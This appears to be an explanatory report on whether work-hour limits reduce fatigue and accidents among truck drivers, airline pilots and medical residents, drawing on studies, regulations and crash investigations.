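For most of the rule's history, drivers recorded their hours on paper. In the 1980s, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, first asked the government to replace paper logs because drivers could falsify them. IIHS's *Electronic log mandate is finally on the books* quotes the transportation secretary calling paper logs "virtually impossible to verify" in 2015. An electronic logging device connects to the engine and records when the truck moves.

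The government required the devices in nearly all long-distance trucks from 18 December 2017 and began strict enforcement on 1 April 2018. It had predicted they would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year. Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller tested this prediction in *Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring*. They used data on four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable truck crashes from January 2017 to September 2018, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*.

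Many large carriers had installed the devices years earlier, so the mandate barely affected them. The researchers used eight of these companies as a control group for smaller carriers, most of which had waited until the law required the devices. If the mandate reduced crashes, they should have fallen most among the small carriers.

The researchers gave early results in MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, where they compared similar parts of 2017 and 2018:

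| Carrier | Hours violations | Unsafe-driving violations per week | Crashes per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent owner-operators | from 10.6% of inspections to 6.0% | up 43.4% | up 11.6% |
| Two to six trucks | fell | up 18.6% | rose by a similar amount |
| Large carriers | already very few | up 6.5% | slight fall, not statistically significant |

In the published study, carriers with a single truck had 43 percent fewer hours violations after the mandate, but 26 percent more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding or following too closely. The government expected the devices to reduce crashes. They made drivers comply with the limits much more often, but these carriers' crashes did not fall and may have risen.

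### Pay by the mile and waiting at docks

Scott, Balthrop and Miller think drivers sped up to make up for lost time. Most interstate carriers that haul other companies' goods pay drivers by output, usually by the mile. Suppose a driver who earns 60 cents a mile and averages 60 miles an hour used to drive 12 hours a day while recording 11, covering 720 miles and earning $432. If the device limits the driver to 11 hours, the same speed brings in $396. To earn $432 again, the driver has to average about 65.5 miles an hour.

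Waiting at warehouses, known as detention time, adds to the pressure. A driver who plans to drive the full 11 hours has three hours of the 14-hour window for everything else. If loading takes five hours, only nine are left to drive, and at 60 miles an hour the driver loses pay for 120 miles. Large carriers can often leave a trailer at the warehouse and collect a ready one, but a small carrier without spare trailers has to wait.

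Waiting may also be tiring in itself. *A Review of Data Analytic Applications in Road Traffic Safety. Part 1* describes interviews by Crum and colleagues with about 500 drivers at five rest stops. Drivers with long waits for loads reported more close calls and more fatigue. Starting the week tired predicted close calls, fatigue and crashes. The drivers answered from memory, and badly run routes could cause both long waits and fatigue.

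The inspection records cannot show why a driver was speeding. Demand for freight was also very strong in 2018, which gave owner-operators another reason to hurry. The researchers adjusted for total shipments and for new carriers entering the business, but shipment totals may not reflect how much more a driver could earn from one extra load. It is plausible that drivers sped to recover lost pay, but the study does not prove it.

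### Replies to the study

An analyst quoted in CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* compared the eight months before strict enforcement with the eight months after and found that speeding violations fell sharply across the industry. He credited systems that report a truck's speed to the company's office. Carriers often buy these systems together with the logging devices. He did not dispute the findings on crashes.

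His comparison does not rule out more speeding by small carriers, because the figures covered the whole industry and owner-operators have no office checking their speed. His "before" period also included more than three months when the mandate was already in force. Later figures don't show a lasting fall either. According to FreightWaves' *DOT*, the share of drivers with speeding violations rose from 4.45 percent in 2018 to 5.07 percent in 2023.

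The crash totals are also less clear than the headline result. Land Line's *ELD mandate hasn’t reduced crashes, study reveals* gives the study's weekly crash totals as 1,717 before the mandate, 1,912 during light enforcement and 1,703 under strict enforcement. Light enforcement ran from mid-December to the end of March, so winter weather probably explains some of the rise. The 11.6 percent increase for owner-operators is better evidence because it comes from a comparison of similar months.

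The benefit the government predicted was too small to see in these totals. Preventing 1,844 crashes a year would mean about 35 fewer a week, a reduction of only 2 percent from 1,717, and the weekly totals moved by about 200 during the study. The results for small carriers, however, do count against a large benefit, because most of the improvement should have appeared there.

More recent data have not settled the question. FreightWaves reported that the Department of Transportation said "confounding factors" made it hard to isolate the electronic logging mandate's effect on safety. Overdrive's *ELDs and highway safety* describes a study in which the American Transportation Research Institute, an industry research group, questioned whether the mandate had any relationship with fatigue-related crashes, though the institute had not designed the study to answer that question.

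### How many truck crashes involve fatigue?

Counting only fatigue-related crashes would be a better test of the logging mandate than counting all crashes, if anyone could do it reliably.

The usual US figure for fatigue in truck crashes comes from the Large Truck Crash Causation Study, in which government researchers investigated a sample of serious crashes from 2001 to 2003. *Unravelling the Complexity of Irregular Shiftwork, Fatigue and Sleep Health* reports that the study associated truck drivers' fatigue with 13 percent of crashes. The review calls this figure too low because investigators struggle to establish fatigue after a crash. Like the NTSB count, the 13 percent figure is not the share of crashes that fatigue caused.

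Other estimates differ widely. When it issued the 2003 reform, FMCSA estimated that tired commercial drivers caused 196 to 585 deaths a year. *I’m Not Right to Drive, but I Drove out the Gate*, a 2025 Australian study, cites an estimate that fatigue is a factor in one in three fatal truck crashes. The review that gives the 13 percent figure also attributes 400,000 truck crashes and 4,000 deaths in 2015 to drivers who were "asleep or fatigued". This must be a mistake, because those are roughly the US totals for all large-truck crashes that year.

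As with flight crews, measuring how much fatigue raises crash risk would also require data on uneventful trips. The National Academies' 2016 report on driver fatigue led FMCSA to set a goal of building a database that links schedules to crashes. In April 2026, the agency proposed creating one from the electronic logs and crash records of about 60 carriers. FMCSA expects well-resourced companies to be overrepresented, which would make fatigue look less dangerous than it is across the industry.

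FMCSA cites a 2011 study in which Blanco and colleagues observed drivers closely and found that safety-critical events became modestly more common as work and driving hours increased, up to 14 hours. Breaks from driving reduced the effect. The findings suggest that some daily limit is useful, but they do not show that 11 hours is better than 10 or 12.

### The dispute over flexibility

Drivers and small carriers mostly argue that the limits are too rigid. Of the 19 comments FMCSA received on its planned database, 12 called fatigue a major risk and said current rules force people to drive tired. Eight criticised the structure of the rules, especially the 14-hour window and the restart. A driver who stops for a two-hour afternoon nap may lose two hours of driving, because the window keeps running. Four commenters mentioned the shortage of truck parking, which can leave drivers to choose between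 breaking the limits, parking illegally and driving tired.

In testimony to Congress for the National Association of Small Trucking Companies, DiGiacomo (2017) called the logging mandate the most oppressive regulation the industry faced and predicted that it would not improve safety. However, the history of the limits supports the case for strict enforcement. Levinson writes in *‘Data Driven’ Review* that truckers, employers and customers have evaded the limits since the 1930s whenever the limits kept them from making money. Flexibility can also benefit the companies that control a driver's schedule more than it benefits the driver.

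FMCSA faced this objection in 2019, when it proposed letting drivers pause the 14-hour window for up to three hours. Many commenters feared that carriers and warehouses would pressure drivers to use the pause for delays instead of rest, and the agency left the pause out of the 2020 rule. It revived the idea in September 2025 in *Hours of Service of Drivers; Pilot Program To Allow Commercial Drivers*, one of two proposed pilot programmes. This version goes further, because time spent working or waiting at a pickup or delivery would also count as a pause. The driver who came on duty at 3 p.m. could then drive until 8 a.m. instead of 5 a.m., although the 11-hour driving limit would still apply.

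The second programme would let drivers divide their 10 hours off in any way that includes at least five consecutive hours in the sleeper berth. A driver could take two five-hour rests, for example. This might help someone who cannot sleep for long in the daytime, but neither rest would be long enough for a full night's sleep.

Neither programme has fully started. FMCSA (2026) announced in August that it had finished trial runs with nine drivers each and planned a full launch in 2027 with 256 drivers in each programme. *Rethinking the clock* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reported that the agency published its data-collection plans in October. *FMCSA Studies How Truck Driver Hours Lead to Road Crashes* (PolicyRisk, 2026) gives 7 December as the deadline for comments on the sleeper-berth plan. Until the programmes begin, drivers remain under the limits as relaxed in 2020.

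The pilot on pausing the window would compare each driver's month under the normal limits with their three months under the looser ones. Drivers would wear wrist devices to measure their sleep and would take a three-minute reaction test every day. This design could detect a fairly small change in alertness.

The study was too small to detect a change in fatal crashes. IIHS's *Large trucks* gives a rate of 1.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles for drivers of large trucks in 2023. If each of the 256 drivers covered 10,000 miles a month, they would drive about 7.7 million miles in three months under the looser limits. At the 2023 rate, they would have about 0.1 fatal crashes. Even if the looser limits doubled the risk, the most likely number would be zero.

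## Did new rest rules for pilots reduce fatigue?

US passenger airlines have worked under new hours-of-service rules since January 2014. The rules set the maximum length of a pilot's workday according to the hour it starts, unlike the daily limits for truck drivers. It is unclear whether pilots are less tired as a result, because published comparisons of their sleep, fatigue reports or performance before and after 2014 are very hard to find. The most useful measurements come from studies of crews working under the European Union's limits.

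### The US passenger rule

The FAA tried to rewrite its rules on pilots' hours in the 1990s. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, that attempt failed largely because airlines objected to the cost. The FAA started again in 2009, and Congress gave it a deadline after the Colgan Air crash.

The resulting rule is called Part 117, after its place in the federal regulations. FAA's *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2012) explains that its daily limits address three things: the body clock, the length of the working day, and the number of flights, since each one adds a take-off and a landing. The limits apply to the flight duty period, which runs from reporting for work until the aircraft parks after the last flight. These are examples from Electronic Code of Federal Regulations' *Table B to Part 117*, with the separate cap on flying time added:

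| Report time | Limit with two flights | Limit with six flights | Latest finish with two flights | Flying time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5:30 a.m. | 12 hours | 11 hours | 5:30 p.m. | 9 hours |
| 8 a.m. | 14 hours | 12 hours | 10 p.m. | 9 hours |
| 5 p.m. | 12 hours | 9 hours | 5 a.m. | 9 hours |
| 9 p.m. | 12 hours | 9 hours | 9 a.m. | 8 hours |
| 1 a.m. | 9 hours | 9 hours | 10 a.m. | 8 hours |

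A pilot who gets up at 4 a.m. and reports at 5:30 a.m. for two flights will have been awake for 13.5 hours if her duty ends at 5:30 p.m. Her main problem is getting enough sleep the night before. To sleep for eight hours, she would have to fall asleep by 8 p.m., when the body clock still promotes alertness.

A pilot who reports at 9 p.m. for two flights has the same 12-hour duty limit, but his duty can span the whole circadian low. If he woke at 8 a.m. and did not nap, he has been awake for 13 hours when he reports and will have been awake for 25 at the end of a 12-hour duty. The limits run from the report time, so they protect him only if he sleeps during the day.

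Either duty can run up to two hours longer if something unforeseen happens before take-off and both the captain and the airline agree. After take-off, the crew may exceed the limit by as much as they need to land safely.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight and Duty Limitations and Rest Requirements* (2022), pilots must also have 10 consecutive hours of rest before each flight duty period, with at least eight uninterrupted hours in which to sleep. The FAA first proposed nine hours, counted from arrival at the hotel. In the final rule, rest begins when the airline releases the pilot from duty, so it includes travel. A pilot who gets the minimum rest and stays an hour from the airport has eight hours at the hotel, including time for meals. Pilots who judge that they won't get eight uninterrupted hours to sleep must tell the airline, and may not report for duty until they have had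 the required rest.

The rules limit flight duty to 60 hours in any week and 190 in any four weeks, and flying time to 100 hours in four weeks and 1,000 in a year. Pilots must also have 30 hours free of all duty each week. They may work up to three duties in a row that overlap the circadian low, or five if each includes at least two hours' rest in a suitable place to sleep. The FAA chose these numbers using computer modelling, in which performance got much worse after the third night.

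Pilots must declare themselves fit for duty before every flight, and an airline may not keep a pilot on duty who reports being too tired to continue. The FAA dropped a proposal that airlines also assess their pilots for fatigue. The last check therefore relies on pilots judging their own condition, and Van Dongen's volunteers judged theirs badly after several nights of short sleep. The FAA also largely dropped a requirement that actual duty periods match the schedule 95 percent of the time.

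### The cargo exemption

Part 117 is optional for cargo airlines. Their pilots otherwise remain under older limits.

The FAA justified exempting cargo airlines by the cost of including them. It estimated that the passenger rule would cost $390 million over ten years and bring benefits of $376 million, or $716 million on more favourable assumptions. The lower estimate falls slightly short of the cost, and the FAA relied on benefits it had not quantified to make up the difference. The gap was much wider for cargo. Extending the rule would cost $306 million, and each fatal crash it prevented would save between $20 million and $33 million, depending on the number of crew aboard. The rule would have to prevent between 9 and 15 fatal cargo crashes to break even.

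The Independent Pilots Association, the UPS pilots' union, sued the FAA in December 2011. While preparing its defence, the agency found errors in its cargo figures and asked the court to pause the case. It then published two new analyses. The first appears in Occupational Health & Safety's *FAA Rejects Call to Expand Rest Rule to Cargo Operators* (2012) and the second in the FAA's *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2014).

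| Analysis | Cost of covering cargo | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule | $306 million | $20–33 million per fatal crash prevented |
| December 2012 | $550 million | up to $31 million |
| December 2014 | $452 million | $3 million, or $10 million in the high case |

The unions argued that the FAA had no right to weigh costs. Congress had told it to write rules based on the best available science and had listed 12 matters to consider, such as time of day and commuting, without mentioning cost. The FAA replied that the last item on the list was any other matter its administrator considered appropriate.

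Another objection to the cargo exemption is that cargo pilots have the same body clocks as everyone else. The FAA had abolished the separate limits for domestic, international and charter passenger flights because the causes of fatigue are universal. The exemption is consistent with that reasoning only because the FAA valued preventing a crash by the number of deaths avoided, and a cargo crash usually kills few people. Someone who accepts that way of valuing safety can defend the exemption, but it gives no reason to think cargo pilots are less tired. The FAA did point to the better rest facilities that some cargo airlines provide for crews waiting while ground staff load the aircraft, as AeroSafety World (2012) reported.

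### UPS Flight 1354

At 4:47 a.m. on 14 August 2013, a UPS cargo aircraft flew into a hillside short of the runway at Birmingham, Alabama, killing both pilots. Before departure, the cockpit recorder had captured them discussing the rest rules that would soon apply to passenger crews. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Final destination*, one of them said that "it should be one level of safety for everybody".

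NTSB's *Crash During a Nighttime Nonprecision Instrument Approach to Landing* (2014) found that the crew's schedule would have complied with Part 117, so the crash is weaker evidence against the exemption than it first appeared. The crew had reported for duty at 8:36 p.m. and were on their third flight. Part 117 would have allowed them 11 hours on duty, and they crashed after 8 hours and 11 minutes.

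*'Sooo tired'* (Werfelman, 2014) uses the NTSB's report to describe the first officer's sleep. She had 62 hours off in San Antonio and flew to Houston to see a friend, where she slept about 6.5 hours on the first night. Her husband said she usually slept at least nine. When she reported for duty on the evening of 12 August, she had probably been awake for 13 hours, and her duty lasted another 9.5. She texted a friend that she was "getting sooo tired", and later that she had fallen asleep on every flight that night.

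She then had 14.5 hours off in Rockford, Illinois. She was out of her hotel room from about 11 a.m. to 3:22 p.m., and had about 5.5 hours in which she could have slept. Investigators estimated that she already had a sleep debt of more than nine hours when the break began.

The captain had about 9 hours and 45 minutes available for sleep during the same break. He had told colleagues that his schedules were "killing" him, but each of his previous three trips had been followed by at least a week off. The NTSB said only that working at that hour might have tired him. It traced his errors mainly to confusion about the autopilot, a belief that the aircraft was too high, and failure to follow procedures. It also noted that he had flown similar approaches poorly in training.

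The probable cause was that the crew continued an unstable approach and did not monitor their altitude. The NTSB also listed fatigue as a contributing factor, which it had not done after the Colgan crash. Its summary, *Crash During a Nighttime Nonprecision Instrument Approach to Landing UPS Flight 1354*, attributed the first officer's fatigue to "ineffective off-duty time management and circadian factors". She had described her own tiredness in writing, which is unusually direct evidence.

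UPS disputed the finding in a statement carried by Air Cargo Next, saying that the captain had not flown for 10 days, that the first officer had been off for eight of the previous 10, and that its pilots flew only about 30 hours a month. But days off do little to prepare someone for night work. The first officer stayed awake during the day on hers, as most people would, so she started the trip with her body clock set for sleeping at 4 a.m. Her choices made this worse, but to avoid it entirely she would have had to live nocturnally on her days off.

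She could also have reported that she was too tired to fly, and UPS would have had to remove her from duty at once. A joint company and union panel would then have decided who was to blame for her fatigue. If it had blamed her, UPS would have deducted the missed time from her sick leave. UPS also put a note in the file of any pilot who reported fatigue, which the union considered punitive. The NTSB blamed her for not reporting, but it also asked UPS and the union to check whether the system really was non-punitive.

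The NTSB has repeatedly called for cargo airlines to follow the passenger rule. Flight 1354 only weakly supports this, because the rule would have allowed the same flights. It is better evidence of how tired pilots can be on a legal night schedule.

### Why crashes cannot test the rule

Fatal airline crashes are too rare to show whether Part 117 works. Rosekind (2011) gave six examples of crashes from August 1997 to February 2009 in which investigators had cited fatigue, or about one every two years. If that list were complete and Part 117 halved the rate, the expected number over ten years would fall from 5 to 2.5. But even if the rule had no effect, there would be a 12 percent chance of two crashes or fewer. If it did halve the rate, there would be a 46 percent chance of three or more, which would look like little or no improvement.

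Even a clear fall in fatigue would be hard to attribute to the rest rules (Part 117), because the FAA issued two other rules within six months of their taking effect. One, in July 2013, covered pilot qualifications, and the other, in November, covered crew members' qualifications and service.

Less serious accidents are more common. NTSB's *Reduce Fatigue-Related Accidents* (2019) counts more than 300 in US aviation since 1982 with some link to fatigue, but that total isn't limited to the airlines that Part 117 covers. A better test would have measured pilots' sleep and alertness on the same routes before and after Part 117 took effect in January 2014. *Shared responsibility for managing fatigue*, a study of long-haul pilots from before the change, provides some of the earlier data. It found that crews already tended to give the best rest breaks to whoever would land the aircraft. Part 117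 made this compulsory by requiring two consecutive hours of rest for the landing pilot in the second half of the duty, which ruled out some of the break patterns in the study. This change in practice doesn't show how much more those pilots slept.

### What Europe found when it measured fatigue

The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, began reviewing its own limits in 2017. According to EASA's *Effectiveness of Flight Time Limitation (FTL) Report*, researchers ranked types of duty by how tiring they were and studied the top two, long night duties and schedules that disrupt normal sleep. Crews rated their sleepiness on a nine-point scale. A later project document from EASA gives the share who scored seven or more, which counts as high fatigue, as they began their last descent of the duty:

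| Type of duty | High fatigue at the last descent |
|---|---|
| Daytime | 16% |
| Late finish | 31% |
| Night | 32% |
| Night, more than 10 hours | 42% |

These crews were working under the EU's limits, yet 42 percent of those on the longest night duties were very sleepy shortly before landing. EASA concluded that limits alone are not enough to prevent high fatigue at night, and the figures support that. If the last two rows differ only in duty length, capping every night duty at 10 hours would lower the 42 percent to about 32 percent, still twice the daytime figure. Because the crews rated themselves, the figures could also understate the problem.

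A second study was more favourable. *Effectiveness of flight time limitations for aircrew members*, from NLR, the Dutch aerospace institute that managed the project, reports that current limits are "largely effective". Duty length was the strongest predictor of fatigue, but start time, previous sleep and time awake also predicted it. Controlled rest, a planned nap in the cockpit while a colleague flies, helped.

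The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because the first study deliberately picked the most tiring duties and the second was meant to cover the rest. When EASA reviewed earlier research for the second study, it found 46 relevant papers, but none on daytime duties longer than 13 hours. Whether the limits are "largely effective" also depends on how much fatigue one is willing to accept. Neither study compared these crews with crews who had no limits, so the studies don't show how much fatigue the limits prevent. They support the design of Part 117, which varies the maximum duty with the start time, but suggest that its night duties will still leave many pilots tired.

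### India's new rules and the IndiGo cancellations

India tightened its limits more sharply than the United States. The Indian regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), announced the changes in early 2024. According to Outlook Business' *DGCA Revises Duty Time Limitations Norms For Flight Crew*, pilots' weekly rest would rise from 36 hours to 48, and they could make only two landings a night instead of six. The legal night, which had run from midnight to 5 a.m., would end at 6 a.m.

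Extending rest from 36 to 48 hours guarantees pilots two nights off, which is ICAO's minimum for recovering from a sleep debt. A pilot who finishes at 6 a.m. on Monday and has 36 hours off is back at 6 p.m. on Tuesday, after one night. The 30-hour weekly break in the US rule does not guarantee two nights either.

The airlines said the rules would require about 25 percent more pilots. According to Business Standard, they warned that they would have to cancel 15 to 20 percent of their flights if they had to comply by the original deadline of June 2024. The airlines had a stake in the outcome, but their figures are consistent with each other. If an airline has exactly the 100 pilots it needs under the old rules, and the new rules require 125, it can fly only 80 percent of its schedule. With 10 spare pilots, it could fly 88 percent.

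The DGCA eventually gave airlines until March 2027 to comply with the pilot rest rules. Sam writes in *DGCA Extends Pilot Rest Rule Deadline To March 2027* that the first phase took effect around July 2025 and that the second, which covered most of the night restrictions, was due in November. In December IndiGo ran short of crew and cancelled thousands of flights. The Wire's *DGCA temporarily relaxes pilot flight duty time limitation for long haul flights* puts the number at over 1,000.

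Little public information is available about how IndiGo had planned its crews. Government officials later blamed over-optimisation, poor preparation and gaps in planning, according to *DGCA Relaxes Pilot Duty Norms for Long-Haul Flights Amid Airspace Disruptions*, a summary by the stockbroker Angel One. "Over-optimisation" presumably means rosters with almost no spare pilots, which would fit what happened. The airline had known the main terms of the new limits for well over a year, and the limits took full effect just before a peak travel season.

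The DGCA responded by relaxing protections that pilots had just gained, which helped restore flights. It let all airlines count pilots' leave towards their weekly rest, which the new rules had forbidden. IndiGo alone could again schedule up to six night landings until 10 February 2026, according to National Herald's *DGCA temporarily eases FDTL rules to help IndiGo recover*. In return, the airline had to report every 15 days on crew hours and hiring, and produce within 30 days a plan for full compliance, according to Central Chronicle's *DGCA grants IndiGo relaxation in night-duty rules for pilots*.

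IndiGo's exemption ended on schedule, but others followed. In March 2026, when airspace closures were lengthening some routes, the DGCA allowed long-haul crews an extra 1 hour 30 minutes of flying and 1 hour 45 minutes of duty. The Federation of Indian Pilots objected that the regulator had no scientific study supporting this and that the extra time could fall in the circadian low, according to Rediff's *DGCA Flight Duty Relaxation Sparks Pilot Safety Alarm* (2026). In July, IndiGo's managing director asked for a review of the rules themselves, saying they reduced productivity and raised costs.

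In September, the federation asked the government to withdraw every exemption. Prokerala's *Pilots' body seeks withdrawal of FDTL dispensations* (2026) reports that it cited six pilots who had died on duty in three years. Without the causes of death, or the number of deaths expected among pilots of the same ages, that figure is weak evidence about fatigue. The federation argued more convincingly that an airline has less reason to hire pilots if it expects another exemption.

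In October the DGCA extended the remaining relaxations for a third time, to 31 March 2027. Crews may make three night landings instead of two in certain hours, provided they then rest for twice as long as they worked. The regulator has said it will not ease the rules after March, according to Hindustan Times' *No easing of pilot duty rules from March* (2026). The airlines still say they need about 25 percent more pilots, and recruitment has slowed. The federation wants the DGCA to check each airline's staffing before it grants any further extension. That would at least show before April which airlines have enough pilots to comply.

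## Did shorter shifts for medical residents make patients safer?

Shorter shifts reduced serious errors in a trial that added staff, but errors were more common with shorter shifts in a trial that did not. Looser limits made no measurable difference to patient deaths in two much larger trials. American doctors spend several years after medical school as residents, treating hospital patients while they train in a specialty. First-year residents are called interns. Researchers have randomly assigned residents' schedules on a large scale, so this evidence is more direct than any available for truck drivers or pilots.

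### From the Libby Zion case to the current rules

Libby Zion, a college student, died in a New York teaching hospital in 1984. A grand jury found that the 36-hour shifts of the residents who treated her had contributed to her death, according to the consumer group Public Citizen's May 2025 *Petition to OSHA to Implement Work-Hour Regulations for All Resident Physicians*. In 1987 a state commission led by the physician Bertrand Bell recommended limits of 24 hours in a row and 80 hours a week, and New York adopted them in 1989. Bell later argued that better supervision mattered more than shorter hours.

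Other states did not follow. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), the private body that accredits training programmes, set the first national limits in 2003.

| Year | Weekly limit | Longest shift |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 80 hours, averaged over four weeks | 30 hours |
| 2011 | the same | 16 hours for interns, 28 for other residents |
| 2017 | the same | 28 hours for all residents |

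The longest shifts are 24 hours of ordinary work plus a few hours for handing over patients and teaching. Residents in some specialties may work up to 88 hours a week. The 16-hour cap covered only about a fifth of residents, because the ACGME reasoned that experience would help the others cope with long shifts. Public Citizen replies that no data show experience makes people less vulnerable to sleep loss.

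ACGME's *Common Program Requirements (Residency) including FAQs* (2026) keep the 2017 limits and require 14 hours off after a 24-hour shift. If travel, meals, housework and family take 45 hours a week, an 80-hour week leaves just over six hours a night for sleep. Because the 80-hour limit is averaged over four weeks, a resident can work 100 hours in each of two weeks and 60 in each of the next two.

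In September 2026, ACGME proposed a revision that would restrict this averaging. ACGME's proposed *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026) would require each rotation, or assignment to a particular department, to meet the limit separately. Two 100-hour weeks in one department would break the rule even if the resident then worked two 50-hour weeks in another. The proposal would keep the 80-hour and 28-hour limits but cut the rest required after a 24-hour shift from 14 hours to 12. ACGME (2026) took comments until 23 October, and the changes would take effect in July 2028.

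No federal agency limits residents' hours. In May 2026 the agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, left the matter to ACGME, according to Public Citizen's *CMS Punts on Work-Hour Reform for Resident Physicians*. The workplace-safety regulator, OSHA, denied petitions for federal limits that Public Citizen filed in 2001 and 2010, and was still reviewing its latest petition.

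European Union law is much stricter. The Working Time Directive limits the average week to 48 hours and normally requires 11 hours of rest in every 24. It began to cover trainee doctors in 2004, and their weekly limit fell in stages to 48 hours in 2009. Countries may let individual doctors opt out of the weekly limit. The EU's highest court has ruled that time on call at the hospital counts as work even while the doctor sleeps.

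There is little direct evidence on how the 48-hour week affected patients. *The effects of resident work hours on well‐being, performance, and education*, a review from Japan, describes a British study in which doctors limited to 48 hours a week made fewer errors than doctors working 56, but the study involved only 19 junior doctors at one hospital.

### The trial that added a fourth intern

The best evidence for shorter shifts comes from two intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors* (Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues, 2004) compared two schedules there. On the traditional schedule, three interns shared the work, each scheduled for 77 to 81 hours a week and up to 34 hours in a row. The new schedule added a fourth intern, which cut the scheduled week to between 60 and 63 hours and the longest shift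 to about 16 hours.

Physicians followed the interns day and night to look for errors. Two other physicians then rated each suspected error without knowing which schedule the intern had been working. They counted an error as serious if it harmed a patient or had substantial potential to do so. These are the rates per 1,000 patient-days, where one patient-day is one patient in the unit for one day:

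| Serious errors by interns | Traditional schedule | Shorter shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Caught before reaching the patient | 70.3 | 55.0 |
| Reached the patient without detectable harm | 44.8 | 28.6 |
| Harmed the patient | 20.9 | 16.5 |
| Total | 136.0 | 100.1 |

Interns made 36 percent more serious errors on the traditional schedule. They also made 5.6 times as many serious diagnostic errors, but the rates imply only about 24 such errors on that schedule and 3 on the other, so the exact ratio is very uncertain. The Japanese review mistakenly gives 5.6 as the increase in all medical errors.

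Serious errors by other staff stayed almost the same, at 57 per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule and 58 on the new one. This suggests interns did not simply pass their mistakes on to colleagues, although the observers did not follow other staff and probably missed some of their errors.

The new schedule gave interns nearly an hour more sleep a day without reducing the total time available for patients. Three interns on the traditional schedule were scheduled for a combined 231 to 243 hours a week, compared with 240 to 252 for four interns on the shorter schedule. The trial therefore tested shorter shifts with enough extra staff to cover the lost hours.

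The study by Landrigan's team did not show that fewer patients came to harm on the shorter schedule. Its rates correspond to about 27 harmful errors on the traditional schedule and about 15, over fewer patient-days, on the shorter one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The team had calculated in advance that it would have only an 11 percent chance of detecting a 25 percent difference in harmful errors.

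### Two large trials of flexible hours

Two national trials then measured patient outcomes. FIRST, which Karl Bilimoria and colleagues published in 2016, assigned more than 100 surgical training programmes to either the 2011 limits or flexible ones. The flexible programmes could ignore the limits on shift length and on rest between shifts, but had to keep to the average of 80 hours a week. In the flexible group, 9.1 percent of patients died or had a serious complication within 30 days of surgery, compared with 9.0 percent in the group under the 2011 limits.

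iCOMPARE did much the same for internal medicine. According to *Development of the individualised Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety*, it randomized 63 programmes and compared how deaths among Medicare patients within 30 days changed from the year before. Jeffrey Silber and colleagues reported the results in 2019. Mortality went from 12.6 to 12.5 percent in flexible programmes and from 12.7 to 12.2 percent in standard ones.

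The ACGME relied partly on FIRST when it removed the 16-hour cap in 2017. FIRST and iCOMPARE both used a non-inferiority design, which tests whether one option is worse than the other by more than a margin chosen in advance. iCOMPARE's margin was one percentage point of patient mortality. Flexible hours passed, but the trial could not rule out an increase of up to 0.93 points, or about nine extra deaths per 1,000 patients.

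The effect of shift length on deaths is probably much smaller than iCOMPARE's margin. In the Boston intensive-care trial, the shorter schedule had 4.4 fewer harmful errors per 1,000 patient-days. Patients stayed about 3.5 days, so that is roughly 15 fewer per 1,000 admissions. If one in 20 of those errors were fatal, shorter shifts would prevent about 0.8 deaths per 1,000 admissions, or 0.08 percentage points. The one-in-20 figure is an assumption, and intensive care differs from ordinary wards, but even an effect several times larger would be well within the margin.

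*Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety*, a review of the evidence, recommends separating errors without consequences from actual harm and deaths. In the Boston data, colleagues or other safeguards caught about half of the interns' serious errors before they reached a patient, and most of the rest did no detectable harm. Supervision can therefore protect patients and keep mortality steady even when tired residents make more mistakes, so mortality is a poor measure of how tired residents are.

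The schedules in the two national trials also differed less than their names suggest. *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Work Hour Requirements*, an October 2025 review by Lark, Airhart and colleagues, reports that the flexible surgical programmes used their extra freedom only once or twice a month. *Assessment of Inpatient Time Allocation Among First-Year Internal Medicine Residents* explains that flexible programmes in iCOMPARE had no limit on interns' shift length and no required time off between shifts. Yet their interns slept an average of 6.85 hours a day, about ten minutes less than the 7.03 hours in standard programmes.

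FIRST and iCOMPARE therefore tested a policy of letting programmes choose, which ACGME had to decide whether to adopt. They are good evidence that this freedom did not cause a large rise in deaths, but much weaker evidence about whether a doctor in the 26th hour of a shift treats patients as safely as a rested one.

Both sides of the debate have a stake in the evidence. Public Citizen objects that ACGME funded both national trials. ACGME also commissioned the 2025 review, and two of its authors, including Bilimoria, had worked on FIRST. Landrigan's group has produced much of the research in favour of limits. The group's next trial is harder to dismiss as partisan because the result went against its hypothesis.

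### Why errors rose in ROSTERS

The ROSTERS trial compared two schedules for residents in six children's intensive care units between 2013 and 2017 (Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues, 2020, *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts*). Each unit used both schedules, for eight months at a time and in random order. One schedule included shifts of 24 hours or more, while the other rotated residents through day and night shifts of no more than 16 hours.

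| | Long shifts | Shorter shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Work per week | 68.4 hours | 61.9 hours |
| Sleep per week | 49.1 hours | 52.9 hours |
| Days with under 4 hours' sleep | 25% | 9% |
| Patients per resident | 6.7 | 8.8 |
| Serious errors by residents, per 1,000 patient-days | 79.0 | 97.1 |
| Serious errors by all staff, per 1,000 patient-days | 131.5 | 181.3 |

Residents' error rate was 23 percent higher with shorter shifts, or 53 percent higher after the researchers adjusted for hospital and time period. But residents on the shorter shifts slept about half an hour more a night and did better on tests of alertness, so greater fatigue probably doesn't explain the increase.

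The two schedules overlapped somewhat. *Medical shift work*, a review, reports that 73 percent of hours on the shorter schedule fell within shifts of 16 hours or less, compared with 38 percent on the longer one. Residents on the shorter schedule therefore still worked more than a quarter of their hours in shifts of over 16 hours. This overlap could have reduced any benefit from the change, but it doesn't explain why errors rose.

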